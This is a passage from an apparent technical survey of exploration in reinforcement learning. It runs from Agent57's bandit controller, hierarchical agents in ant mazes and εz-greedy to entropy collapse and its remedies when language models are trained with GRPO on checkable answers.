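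The researchers showed why this matters with a 15-by-15 room in which an agent and a coin appear at random places. Touching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The best policy for the score walks straight to the coin, while the best policy for novelty avoids it and visits every other square. As the researchers increased the novelty weight, Never Give Up's score-seeking policy failed to collect the coin more often. A single network had to output values of about 1 for one policy and much larger values for another. If the larger values are around 30, a 5% error in them is larger than the value of the coin. The version with two networks was far less sensitive to the weight.

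Surround poses the same conflict, because trapping the opponent earns a point but sends the player back to the start. With the split, Never Give Up's score rose from the level of random play to 9.8 out of 10. A controller without the split reached only −7.6. A controller can only choose among the policies it has, so it can't help if none of them has learned the game.

### How much the controller contributed

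Badia, Piot and colleagues measured each component on ten difficult games, using the capped human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random play's score) / (human score − random play's score),

cut off at 0% and 100%. The cap prevents an enormous score in one game from hiding a failure in another. Adding a controller improved R2D2 by close to 20%. The gain was smaller for Never Give Up with split values, and the researchers suggest that the two changes partly overlap, since a controller can also avoid large novelty weights where they disrupt learning.

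R2D2 has no novelty bonus, so its controller chose only among discount factors. The larger gain therefore came from adjusting how far ahead the agent looks. The scores for individual games suggest that this was also the main benefit for Never Give Up. With split values but no controller, Never Give Up already beat the human score on eight of the ten games and reached 92% of the human level in Private Eye. In Skiing, it scored −19,818, worse than random play, while Agent57 scored −4,203, just above the human −4,337. On these figures, the controller adds about 11 percentage points to the capped average, and ten of them come from Skiing. The experiment is good evidence that a controller that adapts the agent's settings helps, but weaker evidence that the gain came from controlling the novelty weight.

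Rewards for novelty were still necessary to beat the human score in all 57 games. R2D2 with a controller beat it in 54 and had a higher median score than Agent57, but scored zero in Pitfall and 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge. Agent57 averaged about 18,800 in Pitfall and 9,400 in Montezuma's Revenge. The latter is twice the human score but less than a quarter of what Go-Explore scored by working from screen images and reloading saved states.

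### From 78 billion frames to 390 million

Agent57 passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames. The last game, Skiing, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at the game's normal speed.

Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, reached the same goal with an agent called MEME in 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. The factor of 200 compares the number of frames each agent needed on its slowest game. The average reduction across the games was 63-fold.

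Most of MEME's changes to Agent57 concern how the agent learns from its experience. DQN and its descendants usually calculate their learning targets with an older copy of the network, which keeps training stable but delays the spread of new information. MEME uses the current network instead, and ignores updates that would move an estimate further from the older copy's when the two already differ too much. Removing this change caused the largest loss of performance in the paper's tests. MEME also trains all its policies on every episode, whereas Agent57 trained only the policy that had played it.

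MEME kept a controller, but used one central bandit for all actors and 16 policies instead of 32. Kapturowski and colleagues found that the bandit's settings hardly mattered in practice. They suspect this is because all policies now learn from all the data, so a poor choice by the controller wastes less, but they did not test this thoroughly. Separate estimates of task and novelty value were also no longer necessary. A single estimate of their sum performed about as well, because better learning had removed the instability that the split was meant to fix.

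### Switching in the middle of an episode

Agent57's controller decides how much to explore once per episode, and an Atari episode can last half an hour. An exploratory policy may lose a life in a familiar room before it reaches an unfamiliar one. Pîslar and colleagues therefore let an agent switch between two modes within an episode. In exploit mode, it takes the action with the highest estimated value. In explore mode, it either acts at random or pursues only novelty, as measured by random network distillation.

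The simplest trigger is blind: the agent starts exploring after a fixed number of steps, or with a fixed probability at each step. An informed trigger uses signs that the agent is uncertain. The main one in these experiments was the value promise, which compares what the agent expected k steps ago with what has happened since:

D = | V(k steps ago) − discounted rewards received since − γᵏ × V(now) |.

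V is the agent's estimate of the total future reward. Suppose the agent expected 10 points, has since collected 2 and now expects 5 more. Ignoring the discount, 3 points are missing, so D = 3. If it now expected 8 more, D would be 0. A large gap in either direction means the agent's estimates are poor in this part of the game, which is a reason to explore there. However, rewards that depend on chance keep producing gaps no matter how familiar the situation is, a weakness similar to that of prediction-error bonuses.

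A fixed threshold for D would not work across games, since a gap of 3 is huge in Pong and trivial in a game that pays thousands. The researchers used a self-adjusting threshold, which they call homeostasis. It keeps running averages of the signal and aims for a chosen switching rate ρ:

probability of switching = ρ × eᶻ / (running average of eᶻ), up to a maximum of 1.

z is the number of standard deviations by which the current gap exceeds its recent average. With ρ = 0.01 and normally distributed gaps, the agent has about a 0.6% chance of switching when the gap is average and about a 4.5% chance when it is two standard deviations above average. A bandit can choose ρ from four values between 0.1 and 0.0001, and its only reward is again the episode's score.

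Pîslar and colleagues tested switching between exploring and exploiting within episodes on seven Atari games, with three runs of 2 billion frames for each variant. This gave better mean and median scores than epsilon-greedy or choosing one mode for a whole episode. On Frostbite and Gravitar, they also compared two agents that both explored 10% of the time in bursts of ten steps and differed only in what triggered the bursts. The agent with the informed trigger spread its bursts unevenly and scored clearly higher than the agent with the blind trigger.

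No variant was best in every game. With random exploration, the only variant that escaped a poor strategy in Phoenix was a blind trigger with two bandits, one for the length of exploration and one for the length of exploitation. An informed trigger gave the best result in Montezuma's Revenge. Starting each episode in explore mode consistently helped in some games and consistently hurt in others. The total share of exploratory steps did not predict the score, so the timing of exploration evidently matters. But the study compared many variants on few games with few runs, so some variants may have done well by luck.

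Two bandits can also interfere with each other, because when one changes its setting, the scores the other learns from change too. The researchers recommend letting a bandit choose the settings, but from no more than a handful of options.

### The controller must explore too

A learned controller arguably only moves the problem up a level, because someone still has to decide how often the controller tries policies that look inferior. Agent57's programmers decided this by setting the share of random picks to one half.

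The controller's problem is much easier than the policy's, however. The controller chooses among 32 options, doesn't use the screen as input and gets a result after every episode. The policy has 18 possible actions at each of thousands of steps, and the reward may come long after the action that earned it. The controller's mistakes also do less harm, because an episode played with an inferior policy still goes into the training data. Schaul and colleagues point out that such a bandit need not find the best option, as long as it favours those that produce reasonably useful experience. Kapturowski and colleagues' finding that the bandit's settings hardly mattered supports this view, at least for an agent that trains every policy on every episode.

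A controller can also adapt to differences that a programmer would have trouble predicting. *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026) describes a controller that uses Thompson sampling to choose which form of stored experience a language-model agent receives, rather than how much the agent explores. On one benchmark, always supplying past episodes beat always supplying distilled guidance by 7.2 points with GPT-5.2, but lost by 4.7 points with DeepSeek-V3.2. Unlike Agent57's bandit, this controller also uses a description of the current situation.

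### Discoveries that pay off later

The controller's reward is harder to defend. Suppose one policy reliably collects 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge, while another scores 100 but opens a door to ten new rooms. The second may help the agent far more later, but a controller rewarded only with the episode's score will choose the first.

Schaul and colleagues define the ideal measure as learning progress, or how much the agent's best policy improves after training on an episode. Measuring this would require many extra games after each update, so they used the episode's score as a substitute. They argue that an agent often gets a high score by luck before it learns to repeat it, so a high score can be a sign of coming progress. In a small grid world where the agent's values changed as it learned, a bandit that received the true learning progress came close to the best fixed setting. Bandits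 that received less informative substitutes did worse. Even true learning progress counts only the next improvement, not later ones.

Agent57's random picks limit the effect of the controller's bias against exploration. Each policy gets at least one episode in 64 on average, so the twelve policies with novelty weights above 0.289 together get at least about 19% of the episodes, whatever their scores. Before the agent has found any reward, all policies score zero and the margin √(1/n) is largest for those that the controller has picked least, so the shares stay roughly equal. The bias begins when some policy starts to score.

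Another answer is to judge the agent over several episodes. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) trained an agent only to maximise reward, in tasks that stayed the same for several episodes before changing. On a bandit problem with three options, the agent earned more than Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy when each task lasted 30 episodes on average. It needed no exploration bonus, because what it learned in one episode raised its reward in the next. When tasks lasted fewer episodes, its performance dropped sharply, and with too little memory it did not learn to explore. Agent57's actors could not learn this behaviour, because their network's memory resets at the start of each episode.

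The novelty bonus can also extend over several episodes, which helps with the two-key puzzle in Montezuma's Revenge. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues gave a single-policy version of Never Give Up the player's position, room, level and number of keys, and emptied its memory only after every third episode. Repeating the first episode's choices earned little bonus, so the agent used its keys on different doors each time. It averaged 14,660 points in the first episode of each group and 34,040 in the third. This did not happen when the agent used a learned summary instead, probably because that summary contained little information about the number of keys.

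Two newer controllers score their options differently from Agent57. *β-DQN* (2025) also picks one policy per episode, but adds a bonus to the recent scores that depends on how many exploratory actions each policy took. In a test with a cliff, it first used a policy that covers new ground and then moved to one that corrects wrong value estimates. It reached the goal, while plain DQN learned only to avoid the cliff. *MM-LMPC* (2026) applies a bandit to machines that repeat a task and can do it in several distinct ways. It scores each way by the lowest cost achieved so far, minus a margin that is larger for ways tried less often. A way that usually fails but has succeeded once therefore keeps its rank, whereas an average would push it down. However, one lucky run can make a poor option look good for a long time.

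## Robot mazes: exploring with subgoals and longer actions

Agent57's controller picks a policy for a whole episode, while epsilon-greedy can change course at every time step. A walking robot needs something between the two, because one joint movement achieves almost nothing and a single episode may require several manoeuvres. Researchers often study this problem with the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot. At every time step the agent sets the torque (turning force) at each of the ant's eight joints, so it must learn to walk before it can find its way through a maze.

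*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tests the ant on three navigation tasks. In Ant Maze, it has to follow a U-shaped corridor to the far end. In Ant Push, it must walk around a movable block that is in the way and push it aside. In Ant Fall, it must push a block into a chasm and cross on top of it. The ant gets frequent rewards for approaching the target, but these are misleading. In Ant Push, an ant that heads straight for the target pushes the block forward until it closes the path. A flat agent, which has a single policy that controls the joints directly, made almost no progress on these tasks.

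### Why longer actions cover more ground

If an agent in a long corridor chooses left or right at random at every step, most of its steps cancel out. After T steps, its typical distance from the start is √T, so it needs about n² steps to get n steps away. For n = 100, that is 10,000 steps.

Now let each random choice last k steps. The agent makes the same kind of random walk in strides of length k, and it has to get n/k strides away, which takes about (n/k)² choices. Each choice lasts k steps, so the total is

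(n/k)² × k = n²/k.

With k = 10, the agent covers the distance in about 1,000 steps and 100 decisions, instead of 10,000 of each.

Longer choices can waste steps, though. With k = 100, one choice covers the whole distance, but if the corridor bends after 30 steps, the agent spends the next 70 pushing against a wall. The calculation also assumes that the agent can keep moving in one direction. The ant can't do this by repeating one torque, because walking requires its joints to move in a rhythm. It needs a learned behaviour that lasts several steps.

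### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the standard description of such a behaviour. An option has three parts:

1. The initiation set lists the states in which the option may start.
2. The option's policy picks the actions while the option runs.
3. The termination condition gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there.

For example, an option for opening a door can start only where there is a door. Its policy has the robot reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. A single action also counts as an option that always ends after one step, so a higher-level policy can choose among single actions and longer behaviours by the same method.

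If an option runs for k steps, the higher-level policy moves its estimate of the option's value towards

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ × V(the state where the option ended).

DQN's usual update carries information about a reward back one step, while the update for an option lasting k steps carries it back k steps at once. Options can therefore help an agent get further while exploring and learn faster from what it finds.

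The initiation set also lets the upper level restrict behaviour. In an example from Sutton and colleagues, a robot may start its option for docking with its battery charger only when the charger is in sight. This restriction applies however much reward the option has brought before. It is weaker than a shield, which checks every action, because a robot that can still choose single actions can make the same movements one at a time.

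### An upper level that sets subgoals

Someone has to design or learn each option. Nachum, Lee and colleagues avoided a fixed list with a two-level agent called HIRO, whose upper level can ask for any position of the ant's body and limbs:

1. Every c steps, the upper level observes the state s and outputs a subgoal g, which is the change it wants in the ant's position and posture.
2. The lower level sets the torques. After each step, its reward is minus the distance between the new state and s + g.
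3. After c steps, the upper level receives the sum of the task's rewards and sets a new subgoal.

If the subgoal lies 2 units to the right and the ant has moved 0.5 units towards it, the lower level's reward is −1.5. The lower level gets this feedback at every step, long before the ant has solved the maze. Random variations in the upper level's subgoals send the ant to different places, whereas random variations in torque mostly make it twitch.

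Both levels learn at the same time, which makes old experience unreliable. A record may show that the ant stayed still when given the subgoal "go left", only because the lower level couldn't walk yet. HIRO therefore relabels each old record with whichever of ten subgoals is most likely to make the current lower level repeat the recorded actions. The ten candidates are the original subgoal, the change that actually happened, and eight random subgoals near that change.

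The best policies from 10 million steps of training succeeded in 99% of attempts in Ant Maze, 92% in Ant Push and 66% in Ant Fall. VIME, a single-level agent that receives extra reward for gaining information about its environment, succeeded in 2% of attempts in Ant Push and none in the other two, so an exploration bonus did not replace the second level in these tasks.

### Was it the hierarchy or the exploration?

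If an agent can observe the full state, a flat policy that decides at every step can be as good as any hierarchy. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) therefore asked what the second level contributes. They tested four explanations on Ant Maze, Ant Push and two tasks in which the ant pushes a small block to a target, one of them in a maze.

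| Possible advantage | What it would mean for the ant | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Longer steps in training | Rewards travel back many steps at once | Helps, but a flat agent can get the same benefit |
| Longer steps in exploration | The ant keeps to one course for a while | Helps, with or without a hierarchy |
| Meaningful actions in training | The value of "go left" is easier to learn than the value of a torque | Negligible |
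| Meaningful actions in exploration | The ant tries out destinations instead of twitches | Helps, with or without a hierarchy |

Their first test varied the number of steps per subgoal separately for training and exploration, starting from HIRO's usual ten. In training, any number above one was enough. In exploration, keeping each subgoal for more steps tended to help on three of the four tasks and made no difference in Ant Maze. Even with a new subgoal at every step, the two-level agent often made some progress, so subgoal duration alone did not explain its advantage.

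The second test used a flat "shadow" agent, which trained on 70% its own experience and 30% experience from a two-level agent running alongside it. It also used multi-step rewards, so each update added up the rewards from three steps and used an estimate for the rest. The shadow agent matched the two-level agent everywhere except in Ant Maze, where it did slightly worse. A flat agent with multi-step rewards but none of the two-level agent's experience made almost no progress. The flat agent could evidently learn a solution from good experience but could not find that experience by itself.

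The third test gave flat agents better ways to explore. "Explore & Exploit" trained one policy to earn the task's reward and another to reach randomly drawn positions. At regular intervals, the agent chose between them at random, with a 20% chance of picking the exploring policy. "Switching Ensemble" trained five policies on the task's reward and regularly picked one at random, much as bootstrapped DQN picks a head for each episode. Each method matched the two-level agent on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse when the ant had to push a block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble did worse in Ant Push. Keeping the same policy for several steps was almost always better than drawing a new one at every step.

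These agents were flat in that every policy controlled the joints directly, but a process above the policies still chose which one to use, at random with fixed probabilities. The results therefore suggest that most of these tasks needed a process that kept the ant on one course for a while, but that this process didn't have to learn which course to choose. The agents also benefited from having the exploring policy's targets defined as positions on the floor, which suits a maze, and from having a separate network for each policy. Performance dropped consistently when the researchers merged the policies into one network. They did not test whether an agent could reuse its skills in a new task, where a learned hierarchy might have a larger advantage.

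### Repeating a random action

Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, tried a much simpler way to keep an agent on one course. Their method, εz-greedy (pronounced "easy-greedy"), changes only the random part of epsilon-greedy. When it picks a random action, it also draws a random duration n, with probability proportional to 1/n², and repeats the action n times.

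About 61% of these durations are a single step, 6% are at least ten steps and 0.6% are at least a hundred. If the agent instead chose among four directions at random at each step, it would make ten identical moves in a row only once in 262,144 tries. Because very long durations remain possible, the designer doesn't need to know how far away the reward is. Some ecologists use a similar model for animals searching for food, in which the animal picks a random direction and keeps to it for a time that is usually short but occasionally very long.

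Repeating an action produces deep exploration only if the action keeps having much the same effect. In an easier version of Deep Sea, the same button moves the agent right in every cell. An agent that always explores by repeating a randomly chosen action would cross a 20-column grid with a single choice about once in 64 episodes, compared with once in a million if it pressed a random button at each step. If the buttons differ from cell to cell, repeating one of them is useless, and Dabney and colleagues list this version among the cases where they expect their method to do clearly worse than ordinary epsilon-greedy.

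This is often true in Atari games. The researchers added several exploration methods to R2D2, the memory-based agent that Agent57 builds on, and trained each version for 30 billion frames on 57 games. In the table, a score of 1 is human level, and the shortfall is the agent's average distance below human level.

| Exploration method | Median score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 as usual | 16.44 | 0.102 |
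| With random network distillation | 11.14 | 0.151 |
| With a bootstrapped ensemble | 16.62 | 0.096 |
| With εz-greedy | 17.77 | 0.077 |

Novelty bonuses often did better than εz-greedy on the games known for hard exploration, but they lost much more performance on the others. Repetition therefore looks like the better default across many games. In other settings it can be wasteful or dangerous, since an agent may run into a wall for thousands of steps or keep walking towards something deadly. An upper level that monitors the situation could stop the repetition early, whereas εz-greedy fixes the duration in advance.

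### Options that slow learning

An option can also lead an agent away from the reward. *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) demonstrated this in a grid of four rooms with 104 cells. The agent starts in the upper left room, and the only reward is near the corner of the lower right room. Some agents could move one cell at a time and also had four ready-made options, each of which took the best route to one of the four doorways.

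The agent that could use these options everywhere from the beginning learned more slowly than an agent with no options. Before it has found the reward, it values every choice equally, so it chooses at random. In the last room, it has four single moves and four options, and any option takes it back to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. To reach the goal from there, it must choose at least five single moves in a row. The chance of choosing five in a row is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, and the moves must also lead in the right direction.

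Either of two restrictions solved the problem. One agent received the options only after 20 episodes, when it already had some idea of where the reward was. Another had them from the start but could not begin an option in the last room. Once they were using options, both learned faster than the agent without them. A third agent had to use options outside the last room and single moves inside it. It also learned quickly, because it could skip most of the cells in the other three rooms.

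The two restrictions based on rooms depended on knowing where the goal was. An agent that must first search all the rooms to find the goal has already done most of the exploration that the restriction would save. Forbidding strategies have this difficulty in general, because a good ban saves a great deal of exploration, but finding one usually takes exploration or a designer's knowledge.

Jong and colleagues also questioned the benefits that earlier researchers had credited to options. One agent improved sharply when it learned options in episode 20 by replaying stored experience, but another agent that replayed the same experience without creating options improved just as much. In a further test, agents began with optimistic values for everything they had not tried. Options then made no difference to learning speed, even when one led straight to the goal, because the agent still had to try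 all the alternatives. These results come from one small grid, but they show how easily researchers can credit options with gains that came from another technique.

### Who proposes the subgoals?

Early two-level agents often relied on a designer to list their subgoals. Rafati and Noelle (2018), in *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, describe finding subgoals automatically as a major open problem. In one of their tasks, an agent gets 10 points for picking up a key in one of four rooms and 100 for then reaching a car. The doorways, the key and the car are useful subgoals. Their method finds subgoals by searching a small memory of the agent's recent experience for groups of similar states and for unusual events. The upper level chooses among these subgoals, and the lower level gets a reward for reaching them. As in HIRO, the agent can start learning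 to reach places before it has solved the task.

Subgoals can also be phrases. *Structured Exploration Through Instruction Enhancement for Object Navigation* (Hutsebaut-Buysse, De Schepper and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that searches a simulated house for an object. The upper level can add "in the kitchen" to the instruction "Find the red ball", choosing the room from a fixed list. It keeps a memory of what the agent has seen, so it can learn which rooms are worth visiting next. The house has seven rooms and a corridor, which can be arranged in 132 floor plans, and the researchers kept 30 of these for testing.

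In an easier version of the task, wrongly announcing success did not end the episode. After 5 million steps in this version, a flat agent found the object in about 35% of episodes when it was the only one in the house, and in about 20% when there were others. The lower level succeeded almost every time when a program that knew the shortest route named the next room, which shows how much a correct subgoal helps. A trained upper level has a harder task because it must work out the right room from camera images.

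A large language model can take over the upper level with little or no training on the task. From a written description of a locked door, it can suggest looking for a key, which an agent that explores by novelty would have to discover by trial and error. The lower level then carries out the suggestion with skills it already has or learns. A suggestion may be sensible in general but impossible in the current situation. A designer can reduce this risk by multiplying the language model's rating of how useful a skill would be by a learned estimate of the chance that the skill will succeed from the current state. If "pick up the cup" scores 0.6 for usefulness but has a 5% chance of success, the product is 0.03. "Walk to the table", with 0.3 and 90%, scores 0.27, so the agent tries it first. The estimated chance of success works like a gradual version of an initiation set. Using it can rule out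 hopeless suggestions but can't add good ones that the language model missed.

### A controller inside a sequence model

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, placed the upper level inside a network that could already act. They had trained this network to predict the next action in recordings of skilled agents, much as a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The recordings showed agents visiting coloured cells in a certain order, but included no rewards or subgoal labels.

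One task used a seven-by-seven grid with eight colours, which the recorded agents always visited in four fixed pairs. Each recording covered three pairs, while the test required six, in an order the network had not been trained on. One wrong colour ended the episode, and the only reward came after the last cell. The second task was a version for the ant, with four colours. When the network chose one action at a time, it completed the test sequences only about once in a million attempts. If an upper level could reliably make the network visit a whole pair at a time, random choices among the four pairs would get all six right on average once in 4⁶ (4,096) attempts.

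To get such choices, the researchers froze the network and added a second one, which they call a metacontroller. It reads the activations (the numbers passing through the first network) about halfway through and changes them:

new activations = e + U × e.

Here e is the list of activations and U is a table of numbers that the metacontroller produces from a short code z. A switch β, between 0 and 1, determines whether the code changes:

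new z = β × proposed z + (1 − β) × previous z.

When β is near 0, the metacontroller keeps steering the network in the same way, and when β is near 1, it replaces the code. The metacontroller was trained to improve the first network's predictions of the recorded actions. During training it had access to each whole recording, including what came later, but a penalty limited how much information the codes could carry. After training, β stayed near 0 and jumped towards 1 when the recorded agent moved on to its next subgoal. Each code thus worked much like an option, such as "go to blue", with a learned ending.

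For the actual task, a new policy without access to the future chose the codes and learned from the final reward. This agent reached a high success rate in both the grid and ant tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single actions failed to learn within a million episodes, and so did CompILE, an earlier method that also discovers options from recordings.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested a metacontroller that had to choose a new code at every step. It too began with a fairly high success rate, so it did find rewards, but it failed to learn from them. Fewer, longer decisions evidently made it easier to work out which choices had earned the reward. In the earlier ant mazes, however, Nachum, Tang and colleagues found that longer decisions brought no benefit in training beyond that of multi-step rewards. The results may differ because the ant received a reward for every approach to the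 target, while Kobayashi and colleagues' agent received a single reward for the whole sequence.

The learned options were unreliable. When the researchers forced the code for "go to blue" on the ant in the middle of a run, its success in reaching blue rose only from 23% to 36%. The metacontroller also needed clean recordings of nearly optimal behaviour, and the test only recombined subgoals from those recordings. The researchers also had to freeze the first network. When they trained both networks together, the switch usually fired once at the start and never again, and the success rate stayed close to zero. They suggest trying the method on the reasoning of large language models, which also explore one token at a time, but they tested it only on small networks trained for these tasks.

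## Training language models on checkable answers: why variety shrinks

A language model writes one token at a time. Each token is an action, the text so far is the state, and the policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to each possible next token. Developers can improve this policy by reinforcement learning wherever a program can check the result, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or by running code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

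The model has a head start over the agents in Deep Sea or Montezuma's Revenge. Random typing would almost never solve an equation, but a model trained on a huge amount of human text solves many problems at least some of the time, so it can usually find its first rewards without a novelty bonus. It explores because the program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. This works only while the probabilities stay spread out, and reinforcement learning tends to concentrate them.

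### Learning from a group of answers

A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. One round goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight or sixteen.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program calculates each answer's advantage: (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.
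4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable, and those in answers with a negative advantage less probable.

If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. The group average replaces the separate value network that PPO needs, so training takes less compute. The signal is crude, though, because every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If an answer contains a good step but fails because of a later mistake, both the step and the mistake become less probable.

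When all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. For a problem that the model solves 2% of the time, the chance of any success in a group of eight is

1 − 0.98⁸ = 0.15.

The other 85% of groups are wasted. A 90% chance of at least one success would take about 114 answers.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a training system that discards groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong, and draws new problems until the batch is full. This step, called dynamic sampling, ensures that every group in the batch provides a training signal. But *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that it does little for hard problems. Even with groups of sixteen answers, DAPO would discard 72% of the groups for the problem with a 2% success rate, so training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada*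 proposes adapting the number of answers to each problem.

### Why entropy collapses

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters on maths and code. In every run, policy entropy fell steeply at first and then kept falling towards zero, while the test score rose and levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the improvement in score. The first 800 accounted for 94% and 93%, so the last two thirds of training added little to the score.

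One formula fitted all these runs closely:

R = −a × eᴴ + b.

R is the test score, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, a model with an entropy of 0.6 scores 34%, one with 0.3 scores 43%, and one with 0.1 scores 48%. At zero entropy the score is b − a, or 50%, and the formula allows no further gain. Cui and colleagues describe this as trading entropy for reward until no entropy is left. Because the constants can be estimated early in a run, the formula can be used to predict the final score roughly.

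The fit alone doesn't prove that the loss of entropy stops the improvement. Two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will often form a smooth curve when plotted against each other, whichever causes the other. The formula also applies only to runs in which nobody tried to keep the entropy up.

The better evidence is a derivation of why entropy falls. For a small update of size η (eta), under a simplified form of the training rule,

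change in entropy ≈ −η × covariance(log probability of a token, advantage of that token).

The covariance is positive when more probable tokens tend to have higher advantages. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, for an entropy of 0.33. If the likely token leads to better answers, an update might change the probabilities to 95% and 5%, lowering the entropy to 0.20. If the unlikely token leads to better answers, the update might change them to 80% and 20%, raising the entropy to 0.50.

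A well-trained model is usually right about which token to prefer, so the first case is much more common. Cui and colleagues measured a mostly positive covariance throughout training. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimated each token's effect on entropy in a GRPO run. Entropy started at about 0.25 and dropped sharply within 50 steps. During those steps, the updates that lowered entropy far outweighed those that raised it.

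Some of this loss comes from learning, since a model that makes fewer mistakes will be more certain. The loss becomes harmful when the model also stops trying unusual approaches that would have worked.

### Giving unlikely tokens room to grow

Part of the problem comes from clipping, a safety limit in PPO and GRPO. The training program usually makes several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping keeps these updates from going too far. The program divides each token's new probability by its probability when the model wrote the answers. Once this ratio passes 1.2, the program stops pushing the token's probability up, and once the ratio falls below 0.8, the program stops pushing it down.

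A token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore rise only to 0.012 before the next batch. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. The rule restricts increases for rare tokens but lets common ones approach certainty. In the experiments behind *DAPO*, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 but keeps the lower one at 0.8, because loosening the lower one would let training push unlikely tokens to zero. If a token with probability 0.01 succeeded in every batch and rose to the limit each time, it would pass 0.5 after 16 batches instead of 22. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed each limit in turn. Entropy rose without the upper limit and fell without the lower one, as this explanation predicts.

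The higher limit had a modest effect on scores. DAPO made five changes one after another, which together raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 30% to 50%. The higher limit raised the score from 36% to 38%, while dynamic sampling, added last, raised it from 42% to 50%. The gain from each change might have been different if they had been added in another order. Xu and colleagues note that the higher limit does nothing if the program makes only one update per batch, because the old and new probabilities are then identical.

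Xu and colleagues' own remedy works in that case. It multiplies updates by 1 + λ if they raise entropy and by 1 − λ if they lower it. If the updates in a batch would lower entropy by 3 units and raise it by 1, λ is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, and both effects become 1.5 units. The program recalculates λ for every batch, so it acts as a simple controller above the policy.

Cui and colleagues instead singled out the tokens with the highest covariance, since a small fraction of tokens causes most of the collapse. Their Clip-Cov method ignores the updates for a few of these tokens, chosen at random. KL-Cov penalises the tokens with the very highest covariance for moving away from their earlier probabilities. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to the method for users of the verl training software, gives average scores on seven maths benchmarks:

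| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

After entropy had levelled off under plain GRPO, KL-Cov kept it more than ten times as high and still scored better. Changing the training rule can therefore yield more reward for the same loss of entropy, so the relationship between the two is not a fixed law.

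### Why a plain entropy bonus often fails

Cui and colleagues found that the entropy bonus, a remedy long used with game-playing agents, was ineffective for language models. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports weak gains or none.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, blame the number of tokens and the length of the answers. An Atari agent has about ten actions, and most of them leave it in a situation from which it can continue. A language model has around 150,000 tokens, nearly all of which would be nonsense at any given point. The bonus rewards an even spread over all of them. It adds a negligible amount of probability to each nonsensical token, but together these amounts matter. If ε is the total probability of a fatal token at each step, the chance of writing T tokens without one is

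(1 − ε)ᵀ.

With ε = 0.001, an answer of 512 tokens contains no error 60% of the time, one of 4,096 tokens 1.7% of the time, and one of 8,192 tokens about once in 3,600 attempts. These figures overstate the damage, because real models can sometimes notice and correct an error, but they show why length matters.

The same pattern appeared in experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a set of competition maths problems, a mild bonus helped when answers were limited to 512 tokens, but every bonus tested hurt performance once the limit reached 4,096. In Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, the largest bonus lowered the model's score by 30 percentage points with a 32-token limit. With a 512-token limit, it lowered the score by 64.1 points, which was nearly all of it.

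Huang and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only within a "trust region" of plausible tokens, which is either the two most probable tokens or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 99%. The program rescales the probabilities within the region to add up to 1 and rewards the entropy of the result. Suppose the model gives "so" 60%, "but" 30%, and all other tokens 10% together. With a region of two tokens, the bonus pushes the probabilities of "so" and "but" closer together without favouring any other token. If one token has more than 99%, the second version of the region contains only that token and the bonus vanishes.

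This method beat both plain PPO and PPO with an ordinary entropy bonus on the maths problems, on Countdown, and in training for helpful and harmless replies. Its design has a weakness: it can't encourage a good token if the model assigns that token a low probability.

The size of the bonus is another problem. Xu and colleagues warn that it can outweigh the reward signal and raise entropy too much late in training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tests one remedy, a rule that automatically adjusts the weight of the bonus to keep entropy above a chosen threshold. In one version, the threshold was the model's entropy before training, about 0.37.

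### Exploring more only where the model fails

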